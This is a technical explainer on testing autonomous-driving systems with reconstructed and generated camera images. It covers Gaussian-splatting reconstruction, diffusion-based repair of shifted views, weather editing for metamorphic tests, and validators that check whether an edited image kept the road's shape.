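# Vision-language and diffusion models for reconstructing and augmenting driving scenes in autonomous-driving tests

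## Why driving systems are tested on generated camera images

A self-driving car's driving system is the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Before a company puts this system on public roads, it needs evidence that the system drives safely. Some of that evidence comes from test tracks and supervised driving in traffic. Much of the rest comes from simulation, where the driving system runs on a computer and receives generated images of a street. For years, people built these simulated streets by hand with video game tools. Developers now also use image and video models to rebuild a real street from a recording, change its weather, or create a new street.

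Road testing alone cannot show that a driving system is safe. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a system would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, that it causes no more deaths than human drivers do. Some of that evidence may have to be collected again after a software change, and nobody can stage a child running in front of a moving car. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies in six countries, who said they move tests into simulation selectively and keep physical tests for questions about hardware, communication delays and real sensor effects.

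### What a camera-based driving system does

Many driving systems consist of separate modules. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the camera images, planning chooses a path among them, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple example. A neural network labelled every pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other fixed object. A rule-based planner switched between five states, such as following the road or stopping for a hazard, and a controller steered the car along the points the planner set.

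The same researchers also trained a single network on about 14 hours of human driving to turn a camera image and a command, such as "turn left at the next intersection", directly into vehicle controls. A learned model of this kind is called a driving policy. Most current policies output a planned path a few seconds long, and some output a steering angle.

Engineers can test a separate planner without images by giving it a list of object positions and checking the path it returns. A driving policy has no separate planner to test this way, so engineers have to give it images to see how it plans. A chief engineer at a Chinese manufacturer made a similar point to Song and colleagues, saying that testers can test older rule-based systems with object-level models, whereas learned systems depend on large amounts of sensor data.

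### The limits of replaying a recording

The cheapest source of test images is a log, the recorded sensor data of a real drive. In an open-loop test, developers feed the logged frames to the driving system and score each path it plans, often by its distance from the path the human driver took. The images are real and the test can be repeated exactly, but the system's decisions do not affect which frames it receives next.

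In a closed-loop test, the driving system's decisions affect the sensor data it receives next. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle. The simulator tracks the positions of the car and other road users and generates the sensor data for that moment. The driving system plans a path, a motion model moves the car along it, and the other road users respond. The simulator then generates new sensor data from the updated positions. Simulators commonly repeat this loop ten or more times a second.

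A recorded drive cannot show what the cameras would see if the system under test left the recorded path. Suppose the recording car drove down the middle of its lane, and the system steers one metre to the left to pass a parked van. The next logged frame still shows the street from the middle of the lane, as if the car had not moved over. The system may then steer left again, and every later decision is based on a view the car would not have had.

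The test needs a shifted view, which is a camera view from a path that the recording car did not drive. Sliding the recorded picture sideways does not produce one, because near objects shift more than far ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera one metre sideways shifts an object 10 metres away by 100 pixels and one 50 metres away by 20. The move also uncovers surfaces that the camera never recorded, such as the far side of a van.

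In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving policies and found no significant correlation between the open-loop distance error and the closed-loop driving score. The policy with the smallest error (0.73) had the second-lowest driving score (37.7), while the policy with the highest driving score (65.9) had an error of 0.92. The open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks a planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress, ranked eight policies almost as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Eight is a small sample, and the closed-loop scores came from a game-engine simulator. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that small deviations, harmless in one plan, add up over a whole route.

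*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It uses camera views prepared in advance, at half-metre steps up to two metres either side of the point the human driver reached after four seconds. It then scores the system from those positions, giving most weight to the views nearest to where the system's first plan led. Across 83 planners, this score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, against 70% for the best open-loop score. Those planners received exact object positions instead of camera images, so the result supports the scoring method but does not test the quality of the images.

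Logged traffic has the same defect as logged images, since the other cars move as if the tested car had stayed on its recorded path. Li and colleagues found that replayed traffic inflated the collision rate but under-counted the collisions that the driving system caused. Reactive traffic models address the problem for traffic, but the images need a different solution.

### Game-engine simulators

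A game engine can draw a three-dimensional scene from any position, so it can supply every view a closed-loop test requires. The best-known open example for driving is CARLA, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on the Unreal Engine with a team of digital artists. The first release had 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrian models and two towns, one with 2.9 kilometres of road and the other with 1.4.

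The first limit of driving simulators is that people must build their test conditions by hand. Every driving system has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, light and speeds in which it is meant to work. Testers have to cover that domain, but the simulator CARLA began with 18 combinations of light and weather. *SELMA* (2022), a driving image dataset made with a later version, lists 14 predefined ones. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* that adding a condition to the engine takes specialist knowledge and considerable work. They instead listed 52 conditions for image models to produce, from dust storms to the streets of Cairo.

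The other limit is that engine images look artificial, and a policy trained on real photographs may drive differently on them. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, tested this on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A camera-only policy drove a research car down the real street three times and finished every run. In a CARLA copy of the street, it failed all three runs after 20 to 23% of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by hitting a car. When the researchers replaced only CARLA's images with ones rebuilt from the recording, the policy finished all three runs. The test covered one street and one policy in nine runs, and the car in the rebuilt scene still spent 67% of its time outside the corridor of the real drives. Even so, on that street CARLA's images alone were enough to make the policy fail where it had succeeded on the real road.

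Lambertenghi and colleagues call such a result a false alarm. Engineers look for a defect in the driving system when the fault is in the simulator. The opposite error, false confidence, is worse for safety because the simulated street is easier than the real one, and tests miss a failure that would occur on the road.

Game engines are still useful. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark, pairs each unfamiliar situation with a familiar one at the same place and in the same traffic, so a drop in score shows the effect of the change, whether or not the absolute score would hold on a real street. The two approaches are also merging. CARLA's *AI Rendering* documentation now covers both scenes rebuilt from real recordings and a model that restyles the engine's video from a text prompt.

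### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of these image models are diffusion models, which make an image or video by removing noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method its standard form. It begins with a rule for spoiling a real image:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here x_0 is the real image, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and e is noise drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve. The step t runs from 1 to 1,000, and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the image has a weight of 0.72 and the noise a weight of 0.69 at step 250. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. At step 1,000 the image's weight is 0.006, and the image is no longer recognisable.

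Each training iteration uses this rule to mix a real image with random noise at a random step. A neural network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise e, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. Predicting the noise is as good as predicting the image, because the formula can be solved for x_0. For example, a pixel of 0.8 with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.23 at step 250. If the network predicts −0.5, solving the formula gives back 0.8.

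At high noise levels many different images could lie behind the same mixture, so the network's best guess is a blurry average of them. That is why generation takes many small steps. It starts at step 1,000 from pure noise, with no image behind it at all, and repeats one update:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − b_t / √(1 − a_t) · ê) / √(1 − b_t) + s_t · z

Here ê is the network's noise estimate, b_t is the small share of noise added at step t of the noising process (between 0.0001 and 0.02), and a_t is the product of the factors 1 − b up to step t. The program subtracts a little of the estimated noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds fresh random noise, s_t · z. Each step makes the picture a little more definite, and a different starting noise gives a different picture.

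Baresi and colleagues later used a faster sampler with 30 steps. *CosmosAlign* (2026) adapts NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 video model to traffic scenes. It uses rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction from one to the other.

Generation can also start from a real image. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the image up to an intermediate point and then removes it. The noise hides fine detail before it hides the broad layout, so the result keeps the layout and gets new detail. On a scale where 0 returns the original and 1 ignores it, the useful range for rough colour sketches was 0.3 to 0.6. More noise gave more realistic images that were less faithful to the original. In a driving scene, the noise can erase thin details such as lane markings. Baresi and colleagues used 50% noise for one of their editing methods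 because higher levels risked changing the road.

Developers control what appears in a generated image by conditioning the network on a further input, such as a caption, an earlier frame, an edge drawing or a map, during both training and generation. CARLA, for example, sends the restyling model Cosmos Transfer videos of a scene's edges, depth and object classes to fix where things are, and a text prompt to set how the scene looks.

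A network can still follow its condition loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. They trained the network both with the condition and without it, and combined the two noise estimates when generating. In its common form:

ê = ê_without + s · (ê_with − ê_without)

The number s is the guidance strength. At 1 the formula returns the ordinary conditioned estimate, and above 1 it goes past that estimate. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.20 without the caption and 0.23 with it, a strength of 10 gives 0.50. Stronger guidance makes the images match the caption more closely but vary less. It can also damage a test scene. Baresi and colleagues used an editing model with separate strengths for the text instruction and the original image. Too much weight on the text distorted the road, and too much on the image left the requested change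 incomplete. They chose 10 for the text and 2 for the image.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. One network turns patches of the image into lists of numbers in the format a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes an answer word by word from both the image and the text. Given a street photograph and a question, a VLM can name the weather, describe the road works or report that a cyclist is missing. A VLM doesn't generate images, so developers pair it with a model that does. Cosmos 3 combines both in one system. Its VLM processes the prompt and the opening frames, and its diffusion model generates the following frames from the VLM's internal representation.

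### Three operations, three questions

Developers obtain new camera images in three ways. They can rebuild a street in three dimensions from a driving log, now mostly by Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as millions of coloured, semi-transparent blobs that a program can draw from a shifted view. They can edit part of an existing image or video, such as the weather, the buildings or what is standing on the road. They can also generate video of a street that no one recorded, often from a scene layout, which is a bare map of lanes, signs and boxes for road users. For a closed-loop test, the generator has to be a world model, which produces the next camera images from the past ones and the car's actions.

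In practice the operations overlap. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* toolchain rebuilds recorded drives, using a diffusion model to repair faults in the rebuilt scenes, then generates variations of them and runs the driving system through the results in closed loop. Developers also use the same tools to make training data. A false image is a bigger problem in testing, where it can determine the result, than in training, where it is one of millions of examples and may do little harm.

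Three properties of the images matter for that verdict. Appearance realism is how closely they resemble real images, as judged by people or measured by image statistics. Scene validity is whether an image still shows the intended road and objects in the intended positions. Response agreement is whether a driving system responds the same way to a generated image as to the matching real one.

A generated image can look convincing but show the wrong road layout, or show the right layout but contain visual flaws. Baresi and colleagues give an example of the first problem, an edited image in which a straight road now turns left. A system that follows the bend is driving correctly, but the test would record a mistake. An example of the second is a reconstructed car that stands in the right place but has a smeared side panel. In a closed-loop test, the smear can alter one planning decision, which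 changes the test vehicle's position and therefore every later view. If the vehicle then crashes, it is hard to tell whether the policy or the image was the cause. *RECAST* (2026), a method for completing reconstructed cars, addresses this problem.

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, only 61 reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data and perception, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes.

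## Rebuilding a recorded drive so the car can take another path

The camera images in a drive log are enough to build a 3D model of the street, usually by Gaussian splatting, a technique introduced in 2023. According to NVIDIA's *Generate Novel Views with NuRec*, testers using NuRec, the company's reconstruction tool, can move or rotate the virtual camera to simulate a lane shift, a change in height or a different vehicle angle. Image quality depends heavily on how far the new path is from the recorded one.

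### What the model stores and how a program fits it

The blobs in a splatting model are soft-edged ellipsoids. Each one has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour, which may vary with the viewing angle. To colour a pixel, the program first works out how strongly each blob covers it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Difix3D+*, give the rule, which in simpler notation is:

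a_i = o_i · exp(−d_i² / 2)

Here o_i is the opacity of blob i, and d_i is the distance from the blob's centre, counted in multiples of the blob's width in that direction. A blob with an opacity of 0.8 has a coverage of 0.8 at its centre, 0.49 one width away and 0.11 two widths away. The program then combines the blobs along the line of sight, from the nearest to the farthest:

C = Σ c_i · a_i · Π (1 − a_j), where the product runs over the blobs j nearer than i

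The colour of blob i is c_i, and the product is the share of its light that gets past the blobs in front. Suppose three blobs lie behind one pixel. From front to back, their brightnesses are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and their coverages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. They contribute 0.54, 0.04 and 0.07, which add up to a brightness of 0.65. The remaining 2% of the light comes from whatever lies behind them, usually the sky.

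Fitting starts from rough 3D points taken from laser scans or from matching features across photographs. The program draws the scene from a recorded camera position, compares the drawing with the real photograph and adjusts every blob slightly to reduce the difference. Because the formula is smooth, the program can calculate which way to change each number. It also adds blobs where the error persists and deletes those that become almost transparent. *ConFixGS* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives 30,000 to 50,000 steps as the usual schedule for driving scenes. NuRec takes about 75 minutes per scene.

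This procedure assumes that nothing in the street moves. A car that moves during the recording is in a different place in every frame, and a single set of blobs would smear it along the road. Developers therefore separate the still background from the road users. They first track each vehicle through the log with a 3D box, then give it its own blobs, positioned relative to the box. To draw a given moment, the program puts each vehicle's blobs where its box was at that moment and applies the formula to everything together. *Instant NuRec* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, traces this split to research from 2021. Pedestrians and cyclists took longer to model because their limbs move inside the box, and a later method, OmniRe, added them. The boxes also let a tester move a car to another lane or delay its arrival.

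### Why a shifted view is harder than a new frame

Interpolation means rendering a view that lies between or close to recorded ones, while extrapolation means rendering one far from all of them, such as the view from the next lane. Researchers long tested reconstructions by interpolation because they could hold back a few frames of the log and compare the rendered views with them. They couldn't check a view from the next lane this way, because the log contains no photographs taken from there.

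Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, used public datasets in which cars had driven the same streets several times. For lane changes, they fitted models to drives in one lane and compared the shifted views with real photographs from another. Plain Gaussian splatting had a PSNR of 21.36 on interpolated views and 16.37 on the lane change. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better, and a drop of five points means about three times the squared error. All nine methods did worse on the lane change, by a quarter on average. Part of the drop may come from changes in light and parked cars between drives.

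Rebuilding a recorded drive for a new path is hard because many different 3D models can reproduce the same recorded frames. Wu and colleagues note that a model can match every training photograph perfectly without having the right geometry. The errors become visible only when the car leaves the recorded path.

For example, a recording car might follow 20 metres behind a lorry in the right-hand lane, so that its cameras see only the lorry's rear doors. The lorry is 2.5 metres wide and 10 metres long. If the system under test moves three metres left to overtake in the reconstructed scene, the lorry's left side should appear as a strip about 29 pixels wide, assuming a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the strip should grow as the car draws level. The tracked box shows that the lorry has a left side, but no recorded image shows what is on it.

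Three kinds of damage follow:

- **Holes.** The fitting had no reason to put blobs on the lorry's left side, so the program draws whatever lies behind it, or nothing.
- **Blur.** The recording cameras saw the surface of the left lane from the side and at a shallow angle. A few large blobs were enough to match those frames. The virtual camera now drives directly over them, and the lane markings look smeared.
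- **Ghosting.** A car driving straight towards a signpost gets little information about its distance. Blobs for a post 20 metres away may end up at 25 metres, on the same line of sight, and still match the recording. When the camera moves three metres sideways, the post should shift by 150 pixels, but these blobs shift by only 120. If other blobs are at the right distance, the drawing shows two posts.

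### Repairing the shifted view with a diffusion model

A diffusion model trained on millions of photographs can often turn such a drawing into a clean image. NVIDIA's *How to Enhance 3D Gaussian Reconstruction Quality for Simulation* describes one such model, Fixer, which comes with NuRec and removes blur, holes and false geometry. The best-documented version of the method is Difix3D+, by Wu and colleagues.

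Training a repair model requires pairs of images from the same viewpoint, one damaged and one clean. The log has no clean image for a shifted view, so Wu and colleagues ran the reconstruction twice. They fitted a reconstruction to the log and rendered the street from a path one to six metres to the side. They then fitted a second reconstruction to those flawed images and used it to render the original path. The resulting images have the kind of damage that a sideways shift causes, and the log holds the real photograph for every frame. They made more pairs by stopping the fitting early, and by fitting a reconstruction to one camera's images and rendering the views of the others. From 40 driving scenes they obtained 100,000 pairs.

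The repair starts from the damaged rendering, much as SDEdit starts from a sketch. Wu and colleagues treat the rendering as an image at noise level 200, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, and their model removes the noise in one step. At level 600 the model cleaned up the damage but changed the content, and at level 10 it left most of the damage in place. The model also receives the nearest recorded photograph, from which it can copy textures and colours.

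If the model repairs each frame separately, details change from one frame to the next and the video flickers. Wu and colleagues therefore add the repaired views back into the 3D scene. After every 1,500 fitting steps, they move the virtual camera a little towards the new path, render and repair the views there, and add them to the photographs that the blobs must match. They move the camera in small steps because a view rendered far from the existing ones gives the repair model little information, so it has to invent more. Finally, they repair each finished frame once more to sharpen what remains blurred.

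Wu and colleagues tested the method on 20 driving scenes. They fitted each model to images from the centre camera and compared its side views with images from the two side cameras. PSNR rose from 19.95 to 21.75, and FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images (lower is better), fell from 91 to 73. But the side cameras look in different directions from nearly the same place as the centre camera, so this test gives little evidence of how well the method would handle a lane change.

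Filling a hole is also a different task from cleaning a smear. In *GSFix3D*, Wei, Leutenegger and Schaefer (2025) argue that Difix handles holes poorly and loses quality on damage unlike its training pairs. They trained their own model to fill holes by cutting object-shaped pieces out of the rendered images, and adapted it to each scene. On synthetic indoor rooms, Difix lowered the PSNR of one reconstruction from 23.82 to 22.97, while their model raised it to 25.67. Whether the same difference would appear on streets is unknown, but their model was trained to fill holes like the lorry's missing side.

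### Three ways to limit what the model makes up

Later methods give the diffusion model more evidence about the scene, or check its output against the photographs.

SetDiff, the method in *Enhancing Novel View Synthesis via Geometry Grounded Set Diffusion* (Zanjani, Cai and Habibian, 2026), gives the repair model the shape of the scene as well as its colours. It runs the compositing formula a second time, with each blob's 3D position in place of its colour, to map where each pixel's surface lies in the scene. With this map and the camera positions, the model can find the same piece of wall in several photographs. The model also repairs a group of frames together, using several recorded photographs instead of one. In a test on general scenes with few input photographs, leaving out the map and the camera positions cut the PSNR from 18.74 to 17.59.

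Zanjani and colleagues compared the methods on Para-Lane, a dataset of parallel drives in neighbouring lanes, so the scores below compare each method's images with real photographs. LPIPS estimates how different two images look, and lower is better.

| Method | PSNR, one lane over | LPIPS, one lane over | PSNR, two lanes over | LPIPS, two lanes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splatting alone | 17.05 | 0.446 | 16.26 | 0.472 |
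| With Difix3D | 17.62 | 0.234 | 16.87 | 0.271 |
| With SetDiff | 20.20 | 0.208 | 19.47 | 0.233 |

Difix halved the visible difference but hardly changed the pixel error, and the score for matching structure fell from 0.524 to 0.470 in views from one lane over. Its images looked far more like photographs but did not show the street much more accurately. SetDiff improved on all three scores.

On Han and colleagues' lane changes, SetDiff raised the PSNR of plain splatting from 16.37 to 17.84, recovering only about 30% of the PSNR lost between interpolated and extrapolated views. Its LPIPS of 0.192 was better than the 0.204 that plain splatting reached on interpolated views. By LPIPS, a repaired lane change looks as good as an ordinary reconstruction, although many of its pixels still differ from the real photograph.

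ConFixGS checks every repaired pixel against the log before the pixel can influence the 3D scene. It starts from a quick first reconstruction of the whole clip. For each new view, it also builds a small reconstruction from a few neighbouring photographs, draws the view from that and repairs the drawing. For each repaired pixel, the program looks up the distance in the first reconstruction, finds the corresponding point in the street and projects that point into the real photographs. It averages the colours it finds there and compares them with the repaired pixel. With colours between 0 and 1 and an average difference of e, the pixel gets the weight

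w = exp(−e² / (2 · 0.1²))

A difference of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.88, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.14. A pixel that can't be confirmed from any photograph gets 0.3, and one where the first reconstruction is nearly empty gets 0. The program then smooths the weights and uses them to adjust the blobs of the first reconstruction for 1,000 steps, so well-confirmed pixels count most.

When Song, Cai and colleagues removed the weights, PSNR on the nuScenes driving dataset fell from 19.03 to 17.46, and walls and windows appeared that were in none of the photographs. FID still improved slightly, from 167 to 162, so it can improve even when false detail increases.

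ConFixGS also scores higher than Difix3D+ on Waymo data, with a PSNR of 22.88 against 19.46, when both start from the same kind of quick reconstruction and finish with a final repair of each frame. All these scores are for interpolation, since the researchers gave each method every fifth frame and tested it on the four in between. The check is a sensible safeguard for a lane change, but they did not measure how well it works there and show views shifted by one and three metres only as pictures.

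*ReCamDriving* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates a new video from the recorded one and uses the splatting rendering only as a guide to where things are, rather than repairing it. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a repair model learns the kinds of damage in its training pairs and fails on others. Without precautions, their network would also learn to repair the rendering, since that is the easier task, so they trained it in two stages. It first learned to change the viewpoint from only an input video and the camera movement. They then froze that part and added layers that take a splatting rendering of the new path as input.

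Li, Wang and colleagues trained their model on about 110,000 pairs made from 1,600 scenes. In each pair, the input is a flawed rendering of a path one to four metres to the side of the recorded one, and the target is the real recording. In use, the model takes the real recording as input and produces the shifted path. They tested it on 20 Waymo scenes, and the table gives FID for each sideways shift.

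| Method | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splatting alone | 83 | 104 | 116 | 144 |
| Difix3D+ | 56 | 58 | 66 | 78 |
| StreetCrafter, guided by laser scans | 28 | 47 | 51 | 69 |
| ReCamDriving | 14 | 25 | 28 | 32 |

They also trained a repair model with nearly the same network. It had an FID of 41, against 25 for the full method, so part of the gain comes from the approach itself. But no real photographs of the shifted paths exist for these scenes, so the FID compares the generated frames with the original recording. It measures general resemblance to the street, and a lane marking half a metre out of place would hardly change it. The researchers also estimated the camera path from the generated video. At a three-metre shift, the full method's position error was 2.65, against 2.97 for Difix3D+, a much smaller advantage than the FID suggests.

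The two tables cannot be merged into one ranking. SetDiff has the stronger evidence for accuracy, because its reference images are real photographs from the next lane. ReCamDriving has the better record across shifts of increasing size, but that record covers only resemblance.

Speed also limits how a closed-loop test can use these methods. A simulator that runs ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each step, including all cameras. Wu and colleagues report 76 milliseconds for one Difix repair on an NVIDIA A100 processor, but Zanjani and colleagues measured 800 milliseconds for Difix and 556 for SetDiff on the same type of processor. ReCamDriving generates 121-frame clips along a path chosen beforehand, whereas the path in a closed-loop test isn't known until the system has driven it. Adding repaired views to the 3D scene before the test avoids both problems, because the simulator then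 only has to draw blobs. NVIDIA's *ArtiFixer* (2026) addresses the scale of the repair with a model that generates video in sequence.

### Reconstruction in seconds

A company with millions of recorded clips cannot spend 75 minutes of computing on fitting each one. Instant NuRec, which NVIDIA published in July 2026, replaces the fitting with one pass through a neural network that takes about 1.5 seconds for a 10- to 20-second clip.

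The network takes frames from one to five cameras and the camera positions. It estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel, which places points in three dimensions, and then predicts the size, rotation and opacity of the blobs at those points. It also labels each point as movable or not. It gives each movable point three positions, one for the frame itself and one each for the frames before and after it, and the blob moves in a straight line between them. The network therefore does not need tracked boxes, unlike NuRec's fitting. NVIDIA trained it on about 40,000 clips.

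On Waymo recordings, Instant NuRec reached a PSNR of 28.26, against 26.25 for the best of four other single-pass methods. The test used small images and frames from within two-second windows, so it measured interpolation. Quality may drop in shifted views, as it did with a similar model, *EVolSplat4D* (2026). At a shift of three metres, that model's single-pass version kept lane markings and other nearby structures clear but lost quality in the background. A version with extra fitting for each scene did better and was about level with the best fully fitted method.

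NVIDIA also checked whether scenes from the quick method, Instant NuRec, lead to the same decisions as scenes from the slower NuRec. It ran five driving-policy configurations through 140 scenes, six times each, and changed only the reconstruction. The five ranked in the same order by collision and off-road rates with both methods, which supports using Instant NuRec to compare policies. The evidence is thin because three of the five were one policy with different numbers of cameras. The test also could not detect errors that both methods share, since NuRec was the reference.

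Instant NuRec's image quality is somewhat lower than NuRec's, and it renders thin structures less well when it uses few blobs. It needs further training to handle camera arrangements unlike those it was trained on. Three positions per blob are too few to follow a pedestrian's legs, whose motion changes within a fraction of a second. A driving system may use that motion to judge whether someone is about to step into the road. Instant NuRec also doesn't invent content, so filling in the side of the lorry that the cameras didn't record requires a separate model.

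### Whether invented content is acceptable in a test

The main objection to repair is that it invents what no camera saw. The clean pixels on the lorry's side come from what the model learned about lorries in general. Before repair, the missing parts look broken, so a tester can see which surfaces the cameras didn't record. After repair, a tester can no longer tell photographed surfaces from invented ones. Zanjani and colleagues acknowledge that when little of the new view overlaps with the recorded ones, their model may produce plausible images with local errors. They add that such low overlap is uncommon in driving, since most of a shifted view was visible from the recorded path.

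That defence relies on a score averaged over all pixels. A pedestrian ten metres away fills roughly 170 by 50 pixels, or about 1.4% of an image of the size they used. A model could get the rest of the image right and score well on average, yet still be wrong about the pedestrian, the one object the car should brake for.

A test can include invented details as long as they cannot change what a careful driver should do. The usual argument for allowing them is that a test needs a possible street, not necessarily the exact street in the log. If the lorry's left side was blue but comes out white, the right way to overtake it is the same. RECAST relies on the same reasoning when it completes cars. The argument fails for a kerb, a stop line or a space where a person could be standing.

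A parked van can hide from the recording car a pedestrian who would be visible from the new path. For example, a pedestrian might be waiting to cross one metre beyond the front of the van and half a metre in from its road side, while the recording car passes with its camera 1.5 metres from the van's side. The van hides the pedestrian until the camera is three metres short of the van's front. If the system drives three metres further left in the test, the pedestrian would come into view when the camera is nine metres short of the front. Over the six metres in between, or about 0.7 seconds at 30 km/h, the shifted view should show a pedestrian whom the recording car had not yet seen.

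If the pedestrian is still there when the recording car gets close, the tracked box starts only then. Unless someone guesses the earlier part of the track, the rebuilt scene shows empty pavement for six metres before a person appears. The system then gets less warning than it would have had on the road and may fail a test it should pass. If the pedestrian walks away behind the van before the recording car arrives, the log has no record of them, and a system that drives past too fast passes the test.

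Diffusion repair cannot correct either result. The nearest photographs show the van or an empty pavement, so the model will probably draw an empty pavement. It could also turn a smear beside the van into something like a person, and a driving system that brakes for it would look overcautious. ConFixGS would give that figure a low weight because later photographs show bare pavement there. For the same reason, it would suppress a real pedestrian who had stood there briefly. Song, Cai and colleagues list fast-moving objects among the cases their check does not yet cover.

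The objection therefore applies to this log, because no method can recover from it whether someone was standing behind the van. A verdict that depends on the answer has no basis. The reply applies to a different test, in which the tester deliberately puts a pedestrian behind the van and chooses the position and walking speed. The tester then knows when the pedestrian should come into view, and the image model only has to generate the van's paintwork and the pavement. Plausible content is enough for those, provided that the van and the kerb stay in their recorded positions. An investigator replaying a real near miss cannot use this solution, because the pedestrian's position is what the investigator needs to find out.

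## Changing the weather, light or surroundings of a scene

A reconstructed street keeps the weather and light of the recorded drive in every shifted view. If the drive was recorded on a dry afternoon, developers who want to test the same street at dusk or in fog have to edit the images.

The most useful edits for testing are label-preserving. They change how a scene looks but not its label, which is the right driving action, such as the steering angle a careful driver would choose. Turning green trees brown preserves the label, unlike moving the kerb. Snow on the road is a harder case because it may require a lower speed without changing the steering angle.

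### A verdict without a human label

When a model adds fog to a driving image, testers have no recorded human action in that fog to compare with the system's. If the edit preserves the label, they can instead use the system's response to the original image as the reference for its response to the edited one.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Someone checking a program that calculates sines need not know the sine of 0.7. The answer for −0.7 must be the negative of the answer for 0.7, and a program that breaks this rule has a fault. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, applied the idea to networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. In simpler notation, their rule is:

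|N(T(x)) − N(x)| ≤ ε

Here N(x) is the steering angle the network predicts for image x, T is the change of weather, and ε is a tolerance that allows for small, harmless differences in steering.

They changed the weather with a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading kind of image generator before diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. Theirs could learn from unpaired images, so they didn't need photographs of the same street in sun and in snow. They trained it on sunny footage released by Udacity, an online education company, and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos. Then they converted the Udacity footage to snow and rain, and ran three steering networks on the original and converted versions.

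With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the rain images produced 5,279 violations from the network Autumn, 710 from Chauffeur and 656 from Rwightman. Raising the tolerance to 40 degrees left Autumn's count unchanged but cut Chauffeur's to 71 and Rwightman's to 0.

Autumn's count did not fall at all, so its steering angle changed by more than 40 degrees on every one of those frames. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The GAN's edits may also be a cause. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between frames, and the GAN converted each frame separately, so any detail that came out differently in two successive frames would look like motion.

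The rule also detects only inconsistency, so a network that steers towards the kerb in both sun and rain passes. Later projects kept the rule but replaced the GAN. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes editing images with a diffusion model at a strength of 0.2, low enough to leave most of each picture unchanged.

### Repainting a simulator's images while the car drives

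Baresi and colleagues applied the idea in a closed-loop test. Their program intercepts each camera image from Udacity's driving simulator, edits it to show a new condition and passes it to the driving system. The simulator moves the car in response and can record when the car leaves the lane or hits something, so the test doesn't need to compare two steering angles. The test is still valid only if the edit preserves the label.

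One of the three repainting methods compared is instruction editing, which gives the whole image to InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows commands such as "change season to autumn". The model may alter any pixel, including those of the road.

Inpainting can change a scene's surroundings without altering the road. The simulator can mark exactly which pixels show the road, and a text-to-image diffusion model repaints the rest to match a caption. The road keeps its shape and markings but also its original lighting, so a sunlit road may run through a dark forest.

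Inpainting with refinement is meant to remove that mismatch. After inpainting, the program adds noise to the whole picture, then removes the noise with ControlNet, a diffusion model that is also conditioned on a drawing of the original image's edges. The road can change again here, although the edge drawing helps keep it in place.

### Checking that the road has kept its shape

Before an edited image reaches the driving system, an automatic validator compares its road with the road in the original image. A small neural network marks the road pixels in both images, and the validator scores how well the two shapes match, from 0 to 1. The program discards any image that scores below 0.9 and generates another.

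Baresi and colleagues set the threshold using 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns, aiming for images of the same kind to score above it and images of different kinds to score below it. They chose a strict value because a wrongly accepted image can corrupt a test, whereas a wrongly rejected one only wastes time. The validator rejected about 48% of the instruction edits, 12% of the refined images and fewer than 1% of the inpainted ones.

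To check the validator, they showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. The validator had accepted half of the edits and rejected the other half. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs, which gave these counts:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
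| Validator rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

The headline error rate of 3% is the three wrongly accepted images divided by all 87. A tester needs to know what share of the images the validator accepted are invalid, since those end up in the test. That share is 6%, or 3 of 51. At that rate, about 120 of 2,000 accepted images would show the wrong road. With only three errors to go on, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

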